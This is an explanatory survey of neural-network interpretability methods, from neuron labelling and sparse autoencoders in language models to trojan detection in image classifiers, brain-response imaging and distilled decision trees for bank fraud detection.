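A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each unit has a separate activation at each token. The equivalent of a top photograph is therefore a passage in which stronger colours mark higher activations. In "She flew from Paris to Rome", a unit might output 8 at "Paris", 4 at "Rome" and 0 elsewhere. The colours show where the unit responds, but not which words caused the response. In a model like GPT-2, the activation at "Rome" can depend on all the words before it, so the unit could be detecting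 city names or the end of a journey.

The choice of text matters as well. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For each unit, they ranked sentences from four collections by the unit's activation at a special marker that represents the whole sentence. For unit 221 in the last layer, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates, such as 16 June 2006. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

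Searching only one collection would have given a clear but misleading label. To find out how common this was, two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top-ranked or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ranked sets for 25 randomly chosen units, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. Each unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions. In vision networks, single units match human concepts more often than random directions do, but this test gave no sign of such an advantage in BERT.

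Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to geometry. If each sentence is a point, sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The ten points furthest along any direction often come from the same neighbourhood, so their sentences tend to share a subject even if the direction has no general meaning. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the sentences furthest along a direction have different subjects in each collection. Annotator error may add to the effect.

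Some directions had a consistent meaning within a collection of text. In the novels, the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily along a unit's range for 27% of the unit–word pairs. But only about 6% of the pairs showed the same steady trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. The researchers recommend testing any label on several collections.

### Labels written by another model

GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 307,200 MLP units, far more than people could label by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label all of them:

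1. Explain: give GPT-4 some passages with the unit's activation at each token, and ask for a short description of what activates it.
2. Simulate: give a model only the description and some text, and have it estimate the activation at each token.
3. Score: measure how well the estimates match the real activations, for example by their correlation.

In the sentence about Paris and Rome, the real activations are 0, 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4. A simulator given the label "names of cities" might estimate 10 for both cities and 0 elsewhere, which gives a correlation of 0.93. Given the broader label "travel", it might also estimate 10 for "flew", and the correlation would drop to 0.65. Labels that are too broad therefore score lower.

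More than 1,000 units, roughly one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI said the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and most of the well-explained units were not very interesting. Scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations, but people still wrote better ones. Even a high score mostly measures how well an explanation describes the text that activates a unit strongly, and doesn't measure what the unit does next. For example, a unit that responds to full stops might help to capitalise the next word or keep count of sentences.

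*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's labels for units in two ways. The first test checked whether a unit responded to all the text that fitted its label and no other. The second intervened on the unit to see whether it carried the labelled concept through the model. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates, and interventions on the units they described showed little or no causal effect.

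In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) sometimes used automatic labels as a first draft when studying Anthropic's models, but generally found human labels more reliable.

### Searching for a text that a unit prefers

Activation maximisation is harder with text than with images because the search can't make small changes. It can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't move the word "cat" slightly towards "dog". Trying every passage is also impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ possible passages of ten tokens.

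A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Gradient ascent can adjust those numbers, but the result usually matches no token. Suppose "red" has the embedding (1, 0), "blue" has (0, 1), and a unit's activation for an embedding (x, y) is 4xy. Gradient ascent along the line between them ends at (0.5, 0.5), where the activation is 1. Replacing that point with either word's embedding reduces the activation to 0.

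A program can instead keep to real tokens and use the gradient to guess which replacement would help most:

change in activation ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∇a

Here e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the current token and its replacement. One backward pass gives an estimate for every word in the vocabulary, and the program can test the most promising words. The estimate is reliable only for small changes to the embedding, and replacing a word is a large change. In the same example, the gradient at "red" is (0, 4), so the formula predicts that switching to "blue" will raise the activation by 4, but the activation actually stays at 0.

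Gradient ascent can also produce strings of unrelated words. A second language model can steer the search towards fluent text, but the details may then come from that model's own statistical tendencies, as happens with image generators. Bolukbasi and colleagues cite Poerner and colleagues and Bäuerle and Wexler for generating preferred text inputs, but searched real sentences themselves. Most visualisations of language models still do the same.

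### From units to sparse features

Because single units are often polysemantic, researchers now usually display the features of sparse autoencoders or related networks. For a layer's activations x, a basic sparse autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b), x̂ = W_dec f + c

where f holds the feature activations and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of W_dec is one dictionary entry, which training keeps at length 1. The loss is

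L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises feature activations, so that most of them become zero.

Suppose x = (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two entries, with activations of 3 and 4, reconstruct x exactly with a penalty of 7λ. The third entry, with an activation of 5, also reconstructs x exactly, but with a penalty of 5λ. The loss is therefore lower when a single feature points in the direction of x.

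The penalty also makes an active feature's activation too small. With only the third entry active, the loss is (5 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 5 − λ/2. If λ is 1, the feature's activation is 4.5 instead of 5. Ameisen and colleagues used a penalty based on the function tanh, which levels off near 1, so the penalty barely reduces the activation of a feature that is already strongly active.

Their page for a feature shows the passages that activate it most and others that activate it less or not at all, with the tokens highlighted. It also lists the output tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses, which shows a little of what the feature does. But all the passages come from a fixed set of public datasets, so the BERT result is still a reason to check a label on other text.

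Ameisen and colleagues also compared raw units with features from transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders. The features did better on automatic measures of interpretability and on reconstruction, even when the researchers ignored the units' weaker activations, which are harder to interpret. A dictionary can also have far more features than the model has units. Theirs had up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

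Even these large dictionaries left a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku. On average, 88 features were active at each token in the research model and 235 in Haiku, so interpreting even one token means reading many features. Some features were still polysemantic. For example, one that Ameisen and colleagues used to explain a sentence about the basketball player Michael Jordan responded more strongly to the word "synergy". The 2026 study of vision autoencoders described earlier found a different fault in the autoencoders, which split concepts that should have stayed whole.

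### Replacement models

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, so it can show what a layer represents without showing how the layer computed it. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and learns to reproduce the MLP's output, which makes it a distilled copy of one part of the model. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues used, a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

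ŷ^ℓ = Σ W^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′, summed over layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

L = Σ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖Wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

Here y^ℓ is the real output of the MLP in layer ℓ, ŷ^ℓ is the copy's version of that output, aᵢ is the activation of feature i, and Wᵢ contains all of that feature's output weights.

The researchers then replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with the transcoder's output. On prompts where the original model was no more than 80% confident, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's only 50% of the time. Even though this test excluded easy cases, that is low fidelity for something meant to explain the model.

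To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore added the transcoder's errors back as fixed terms and kept the original attention patterns. The output then matched the original model's exactly, but only because of this correction. They next drew an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. An edge's strength is the source's activation multiplied by the weight that connects it to the target. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a second feature adds 3 to the sum of the second feature's inputs.

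In one example, the 18-layer model receives "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the invented acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital" feed into features that promote a D, and features for "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G. These paths combine in features that promote "DA" and then "DAG". Other features respond to being inside an acronym that starts with N.

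The group tested this account on the original model by changing the features for one word to the negative of their normal values. Doing so for "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for "DA", as expected from the graph. "National" had little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect its main role is to direct the model's attention, which the method can't explain because it holds the attention patterns fixed.

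The error terms can account for a substantial part of a graph. A graph for another acronym had 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, so 13% of the input to its nodes, weighted by their influence, came from errors or from nodes the researchers had removed to keep the graph readable. At the default setting, the graph had 55 nodes and this share rose to 30%.

A stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to an error. Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from one feature, and that feature gets 80% of its input from the prompt. Each step is 80% complete, but only 64% of the output's input traces back to the prompt. In one published graph, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

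A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku. An addition problem in *Circuit Tracing*, 36 + 59, shows how well the graph predicts this model's behaviour. The graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. But suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 = 12 would suggest. The graph correctly separated the two parts of the calculation but did not predict the exact digit.

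In more general tests, changes to the replacement model and to the original had reasonably similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers. Larger dictionaries improved the interpretability scores and reconstruction but were, if anything, less faithful on these tests. A better description of what activates each feature therefore doesn't guarantee a better copy of the computation.

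The graphs may be useful even when nobody can fully read them. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* trained a classifier on their structure and found that it could identify incorrect steps in a model's written reasoning.

### Models trained with few connections

Transcoders explain an ordinary model through an approximation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoided the approximation by training small language models whose weights are easier to interpret. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with every weight in use and gradually reduced the number kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A unit with few connections has less opportunity to take part in unrelated computations.

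The OpenAI researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything else at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same overall prediction error. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

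One of the circuits closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early MLP computes two values. The first is positive for either kind of opening mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where its sign determines which mark the model produces.

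A language model's circuit for closing lists made it possible to predict one of the model's errors. To tell a nested list from a flat one, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, as does one in five, but two in 40 give only 0.05. Any fixed threshold will therefore confuse some long nested lists with short flat ones. Gao and colleagues found that the full model fails on long nested lists, as do dense models of similar ability. Someone who looked only at the passages that activate the bracket signal would have had no reason to expect these failures.

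The researchers chose these circuits partly because they looked simple, and each still took a researcher about a day. In larger tasks, concepts are often spread over several nodes that also do other things. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of comparable ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect to train frontier models this way.

To connect the method to existing models, researchers trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became far more likely to produce the other mark. A similar test with colons in Python code had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense model has corresponding signals, but don't show that it processes them with an equally simple circuit.

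Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, applied automatic labelling to single weights. For each weight, their program sets it to zero and finds the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short Python functions that try to pick out such places in any text. To test a function, the program ablates the weight everywhere except where the function applies, and then everywhere that it does apply. If CE is the average prediction error (cross-entropy),

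recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / (CE_∅ − CE₀)

where CE₀ is the normal error, CE_∅ is the error with the weight removed everywhere, and CE_f is the error with the weight restored where the function applies. The "inverse" uses the same formula with the weight restored only where the function does not apply. The final score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

Suppose removing the weight raises the error from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the function applies lowers the error to 2.002, so recovery is 0.8. Restoring it only everywhere else lowers the error to 2.009, so the inverse is 0.1. The score is therefore 0.8, above the threshold of 0.75. The function must also apply to no more than half the text, because a function that always applied would recover everything.

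The researchers tested MLP weights in a sparse code model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Zero weights do not count in the results:

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the function | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
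| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Almost all the apparent explanations for Pythia failed on new text, a danger that BERT's unit 221 also illustrated. The sparse models did much better, but most of their non-zero weights still had no reliable description. Even a successful description covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes there.

### Words that a model is ready to produce

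In July 2026, Anthropic published a different method, which displays a large model's activations as lists of words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) wanted to find the concepts that a model could put into words, including those that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. They applied the method mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

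At each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer adds to. The last layer's version, multiplied by a fixed matrix W_U, gives a score for each possible next token. An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U to earlier layers too, but the same concept may look different there. Gurnee and colleagues therefore calculated how a small change to the stream h at layer ℓ affects its final version, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

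J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before W_U. The output ranks every word in the vocabulary by how strongly the activations tend to promote it, now or later. Averaging over prompts removes effects peculiar to one context. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of derivatives.

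When the model must complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses this, the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and left everything else unchanged. If the first two numbers in (5, 1, 7) were those amounts, the swap would give (1, 5, 7). After the swap, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

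Across 50 prompts with a known unspoken step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. This would be unlikely if the first swap worked only because the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8".

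Gurnee and colleagues also represented each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply it. They split this average into a part made from a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented it from altering the relevant lens directions. A display that ranks directions by variance could therefore miss the ones that matter most for this kind of reasoning.

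Other processing seems to depend much less on the lens directions. After a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" and asked the model for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. The answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each token, across many layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or sentiment judgements.

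The researchers compare these directions to a "global workspace", a proposed system in the brain that makes a small amount of information available to many processes. The evidence from the swaps doesn't depend on this comparison. The researchers take no position on whether language models have subjective experience. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face's site, reproduced a small example of the lens on an open model and concludes that the work doesn't settle that question.

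The basic lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the network, where either the model has no such concepts yet or the method fails to detect them. In a broader test, the researchers replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in prompts that asked different things about it, such as the capital or language of France. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worked poorly, so a word's absence from the lens is weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

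## Who uses these techniques, and for what

Most of the research so far studies the techniques themselves, but engineers have used activation displays to help shrink networks, neuroscientists have synthesised images to show to monkeys and people, and a bank has tested distilled trees for detecting card fraud. Few of these users have measured how much the technique helped.

### Trimming a network during training

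A network's designer has to choose how many layers to use and how many filters to put in each. The usual method is trial and error, and each trial can take days of training. Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues (2018) built *DeepEyes*, a tool that displays activations during training so that a designer can notice a badly sized layer early.

The tool first shows which layers have settled enough to be worth examining. It samples patches from the training images, takes the activations of all of a layer's filters on a patch, and divides them by their total so that they add up to 1. It then calculates the perplexity of these shares p:

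perplexity = 2^H, with H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Perplexity is roughly the number of filters that share the response. With four filters, activations of (8, 0, 0, 0) have a perplexity of 1, (4, 4, 0, 0) have 2, and (2, 2, 2, 2) have 4. A histogram of perplexity values shifts as the layer learns, and when it stops shifting, the designer can start examining the individual filters.

A dead filter is easy to find because its highest activation stays near zero on every patch. A filter that responds strongly to every patch is just as useless, since its output says nothing about the image. To find near-duplicates, the tool compares the activations a and b of two filters on the same patches:

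similarity = Σ min(a, b) / Σ max(a, b)

If one filter gives 4, 0 and 2 on three patches and another gives 2, 0 and 2, their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. A layer with many similar filters is probably too large.

In a standard network for handwritten digits, ten of the 20 first-layer filters barely responded to anything. Pezzotti and colleagues cut that layer to ten filters. They also cut the first fully connected layer from 500 units to 100, which removed four-fifths of its weights, and accuracy stayed at 98.2% after both changes.

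Their medical example is a network that detects dividing cell nuclei in images of tumour tissue. Pathologists count these nuclei to judge how aggressive a tumour is. The display showed that images with and without dividing nuclei were already well separated when they reached the first fully connected layer. The researchers removed that layer and retrained the network, and accuracy stayed at 95.9%. The network's developers said they had reached the same conclusion after several blind modifications.

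That reply is good evidence that the layer was redundant, but weaker evidence that the tool is useful, because the developers had managed without it. Neither example includes a comparison with simply halving a layer and retraining, which might work just as well on an easy task like recognising digits.

In a third example, the researchers examined AlexNet while retraining it to recognise photographic styles. A face detector in the fifth layer helped little, because faces appear in both "romantic" and "vintage" photographs. Images labelled "geometric composition", which have large plain areas, hardly activated any filter in that layer. The diagnosis is plausible, but the researchers did not redesign the layer to test whether accuracy would rise above the 34.5% already reported for this task.

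Large companies have built similar tools for their own staff. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) designed *ActiVis* with more than 15 researchers and engineers at Facebook, which then deployed it on its machine-learning platform. The tool combines a diagram of the whole model with unit activations for a single input or a user-defined group of inputs. An engineer could, for example, compare the average activations for questions that a model classified correctly with those for questions it got wrong. According to The Next Platform, a technology news site, the tool suits people who want to apply existing models to their own data without studying the details. Its deployment shows demand for such a display, but not that its users built better models.

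### Looking for a planted flaw

Measuring whether pictures help people find faults is easier when the experimenter already knows the faults. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used a ResNet50 with 12 deliberate flaws, known as trojans. Each makes the network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger is present. Four triggers are small patches, such as a smiley face that makes the network answer "bullfrog". Four are styles that cover the whole image, such as wood grain. The other four are ordinary objects, such as a fork, which can make the network answer "cicada".

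The researchers used nine methods to make pictures for each flaw and kept the ten best from each method. They then asked 1,000 people to pick the trigger from eight options. Nine groups of 100 each saw the pictures from a different method, and a tenth group saw all of them.

Someone who guesses would be right 12.5% of the time. The best single method reached 49%. The same correction for guessing as in the forced-choice tests, but with eight options, gives the share k of cases in which people knew the answer:

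0.49 = k + (1 − k)/8, so k ≈ 0.42

The best pictures revealed the trigger about two times in five. Seeing all the pictures together gave the highest average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The best methods searched for patches that change the network's answer when added to other photographs. Two used an image generator to draw the patches, and a third looked for natural images with similar effects. Activation maximisation with the wave method from *Feature Visualization* was among the least successful. It did better when a small pattern-drawing network produced the image, though only for the output unit of the affected class.

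Pictures of units inside the network helped less. To choose these units, the researchers doubled the activation of each unit in the second-to-last layer and kept the ten that most raised the score of the affected class. They suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many units, and that each unit's picture also contains distracting material unrelated to the trigger. Superposition would explain both the spread across units and the unrelated material.

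None of the methods helped people find the style triggers, even though these produced the wrong answer 82% to 100% of the time, compared with 31% to 43% for the object triggers. A style may be hard to recognise in a synthesised picture because such pictures often have strange textures anyway.

The researchers also tested 16 kinds of saliency map, and gave them an advantage by supplying images that contained the trigger. Most struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector did.

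A follow-up competition asked for better methods. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that one entry, RFLA-Gen2, beat the record of 49%. It trains an image generator to produce patches that cause the wrong answer. The competition also included four secret triggers, which the entrants had to name themselves without a list of options:

| Entry | "Lawn mower" | "Drum" | "Coho salmon" | "Punching bag" |
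|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trigger | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| SNAFUE | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
| TextCAVs | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |

Some wrong guesses show why the task is hard. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves go with a punching bag. A picture that strongly activates an output unit tends to show the normal evidence for its class, which can hide a weaker response to something that doesn't belong. Prototype Generation found that maximising the class score had this effect, and switching to a different objective did not eliminate the problem.

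TextCAVs found all four triggers without making any pictures. It uses CLIP to turn a word into a direction v in the network's activation space, then calculates how much the class score S would change along that direction:

sensitivity = v · ∇S

It does the same for an unaltered network and ranks words by the difference. Suppose that, for "drum", the word "cymbal" has a sensitivity of 0.9 in the flawed network and 0.85 in the normal one, while "carrot" has 0.6 and 0.1. "Carrot" ranks higher because its difference is 0.5, compared with 0.05 for "cymbal".

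RFLA-Gen2 also used an unaltered network, so both entries that found every secret trigger had a normal model for comparison. An engineer who suspects a fault in a new model may not have a normal version to compare it with. The entrants also knew which four classes to examine, whereas an engineer looking for an unknown fault might have to search all 1,000. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn planted flaws unusually strongly, so real faults may be much harder to find. Still, several methods have now helped people identify the patch and object triggers, which is direct evidence that synthesised images can be useful for debugging.

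### Images for living brains

Neuroscientists studying a cell face a similar problem to researchers studying an artificial unit, but have much less time, since they can show an animal thousands of images in a recording session but not millions. They can choose or synthesise those images using a network that predicts the cell's responses, as Cowley and colleagues did.

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, extended the approach to people. They note that Bashivan and colleagues had already used synthesised images to drive responses in macaque V4 in 2019. They used functional MRI, which measures activity indirectly in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. To predict each voxel's response, they took about 78,000 activations from all levels of Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1, and fitted a weighted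 sum:

predicted response = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x)

Here fₖ(x) is the k-th activation for image x. The weights w act as an extra unit on top of the network, so ordinary gradient ascent can generate an image for a voxel as it does for an artificial unit.

Images for voxels in V2, an early visual area, had high-contrast patches in the part of the visual field that the voxel covers. Images for face-selective regions had eyes and mouths, and those for scene-selective regions had buildings and streets. These results are reassuring because they match what neuroscientists already knew, but they add little new about the brain. Images for voxels behind one of the scene regions resembled upright bodies, which would be a new finding if an experiment confirmed it.

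The researchers then made images for five whole brain regions and showed them to two people in a scanner. Four of the five regions responded more strongly to images made for them than to images made for the other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for the first person but only in the face region for the second.

In another test, they made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. Three of the five targeted regions responded significantly more, so the images' effect wasn't limited to the people whose scans were used to make them. But the test compared synthesised images only with each other, such as a face with an image made for a scene region, so it doesn't show that a synthetic face activates the face region more strongly than a photograph of a face would.

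Gradient descent can also find the images that activate a cell least. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues did this for cells in macaque V1 and V4 in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026). A cell that fires 10 times a second at rest might fire 25 times for one pattern and only twice for another. An artificial unit that outputs zero at rest, as many ReLU units do, cannot show such a decrease.

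The researchers recorded 453 cells in V1 and 394 in V4 and trained networks to predict their responses. They kept the cells that the networks predicted well, 98% of those in V1 but only 52% in V4. For each of these cells, they synthesised the most and least activating images and searched 1.2 million photographs for real examples. They concentrated the analysis on cells that respond in a graded way to many images, since cells that are nearly silent most of the time can't be suppressed much further.

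For each of these cells, the researchers compared the ten least activating photographs using DreamSim, the measure of visual similarity mentioned earlier. These photographs resembled one another more than they resembled random ones, and about as closely as the ten most activating photographs resembled one another. In V4, for example, one contour or texture might excite a cell while a different one suppressed it.

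To test the simpler explanation that the suppressing images merely lack whatever the cell prefers, the researchers simulated two classic kinds of V1 cell. Neither matched the real cells. One was suppressed only by a shifted version of its preferred stripes, and the other had no coherent set of least activating images.

The recordings also support the networks' predictions. Among test photographs that the animals had seen, the one with the lowest predicted response usually produced activity below the cell's resting rate. A stricter test would be to synthesise a suppressing image and show it to the animal, as other researchers have done with activating images. Each network's choices were also checked against the other networks, but all of them had been trained on the same recordings and could share some errors.

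A V4 cell's most and least activating images help to predict its response to an ordinary photograph, but they leave most of the variation unexplained. The researchers plotted 200,000 images by their similarity to these two kinds of image. For the graded cells, position on the plot explained an average of 23% of the variation in predicted responses, compared with 4% when the reference points were random images.

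Neuroscience methods have also helped researchers study artificial networks. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* fitted AlexNet's responses to drawn shapes with a formula that describes a V4 cell by the curve it prefers and where that curve lies on a shape's outline. Many units matched the formula about as well as typical V4 cells do. In an untrained copy of the network, only about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5 with the formula, and none matched it as well as the best trained units. Most of the resemblance therefore came from training rather than from the network's layout alone.

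### Reading filters in DNA

Filter displays work particularly well in genetics, where the input has only four symbols. A program can write a DNA sequence as four rows of numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 wherever that row's letter occurs and a 0 everywhere else. The four slices of a first-layer filter then have the same meaning in every network, just as the red, green and blue slices do for photographs.

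Suppose a filter covers four positions, with a weight of 1 for the letters T, A, T and A in turn and −1 for every other letter. It scores TATA 4, TACA 2 and GGGG −4. Drawing the weights as letters of different heights shows a short pattern, or motif, which a biologist can compare with sequences known to bind particular proteins. A match suggests what the filter detects. The lack of a match is harder to interpret, because several filters may each detect part of one motif.

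### Distilled trees at a bank

Banks have practical reasons to copy neural networks into simple models. European regulators expect them to understand the models they use, some of their computer systems can run only simple rules, and they may have only a fraction of a second to approve or refuse an online card payment. Biehler and colleagues tested whether a decision tree distilled from a neural network could detect more fraud within these limits.

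They used just over a million payments to one French online retailer, of which 0.07% were fraudulent. A model that approved everything would be 99.93% accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure here. They instead combined R, the share of the stolen money that a model catches, with P, the share of its alerts that are correct:

score = 2RP / (R + P)

An ordinary tree seven tests deep scored 0.260, a distilled tree of the same depth scored 0.407, and the teacher network scored 0.412. The distilled tree caught 33% of the stolen money, compared with 18% for the ordinary tree. The scores imply that about 53% of the distilled tree's alerts were correct, compared with about 45% of the ordinary tree's.

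Repeating the fraudulent cases in the training data also improved the ordinary tree, which had trouble partly because fraud was so rare. A tree of depth 4 trained this way scored 0.398, compared with 0.404 for the distilled tree of the same depth and 0.408 for the best distilled tree at any depth. Distillation's advantage over this much simpler remedy was therefore small for shallow trees, but it grew for deeper ones, where the trees trained on repeated cases did worse. A bank that wants a readable model would probably choose depth 4 anyway, since such a tree has at most 16 leaves, compared with 128 at depth 7.

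Biehler and colleagues also estimated how much of a debt the bank loses when a customer defaults. The bank can observe this only for people who have defaulted, so it had 890,000 labelled accounts and 5.8 million unlabelled ones. The teacher network estimated the loss for some of the unlabelled accounts, and the student tree trained on these estimates and the observed losses.

At depth 7, distillation raised the share of the tree's predictions within 5 percentage points of the true loss from 27.6% to 34.7%. But it lowered the share within 20 points from 93.6% to 89.2%, and the average squared error hardly changed. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much large errors cost the bank. Both sets of results come from past data, so they don't show how the trees would perform in daily use.

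### Teaching, and reasons not to use the displays

In a classroom, a network can be small enough to draw completely. Pezzotti and colleagues point out that diagrams with a line for every weight are limited mainly to teaching, because they become unreadable for networks with millions of connections. NeuroViz, the live display described earlier, draws small networks in this way. One could test what its users learn by having them predict what a network does after a weight changes.

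Engineers who work with large networks have reasons to avoid some of these techniques. The machine-learning experts who advised on DeepEyes said images reconstructed from late layers can be hard to interpret and don't help them decide how many layers or filters to use, so DeepEyes shows real image patches instead.

Casper and colleagues observe that interpretability tools have found comparatively few previously unknown faults. They blame this partly on tools that need a dataset containing examples of the fault. An engineer who has such a dataset can run the network on it and look at the mistakes, which may be as informative as a visualisation and takes less effort. Synthesised images don't require such a dataset, but the engineer has to work out what an unnatural picture shows.

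Biehler and colleagues report that retail banks mostly rely on logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to estimate a probability, and on shallow decision trees. This means there is often no network to visualise. Staff can read the regressions and trees directly, so they need distillation only if it makes the tree more accurate.
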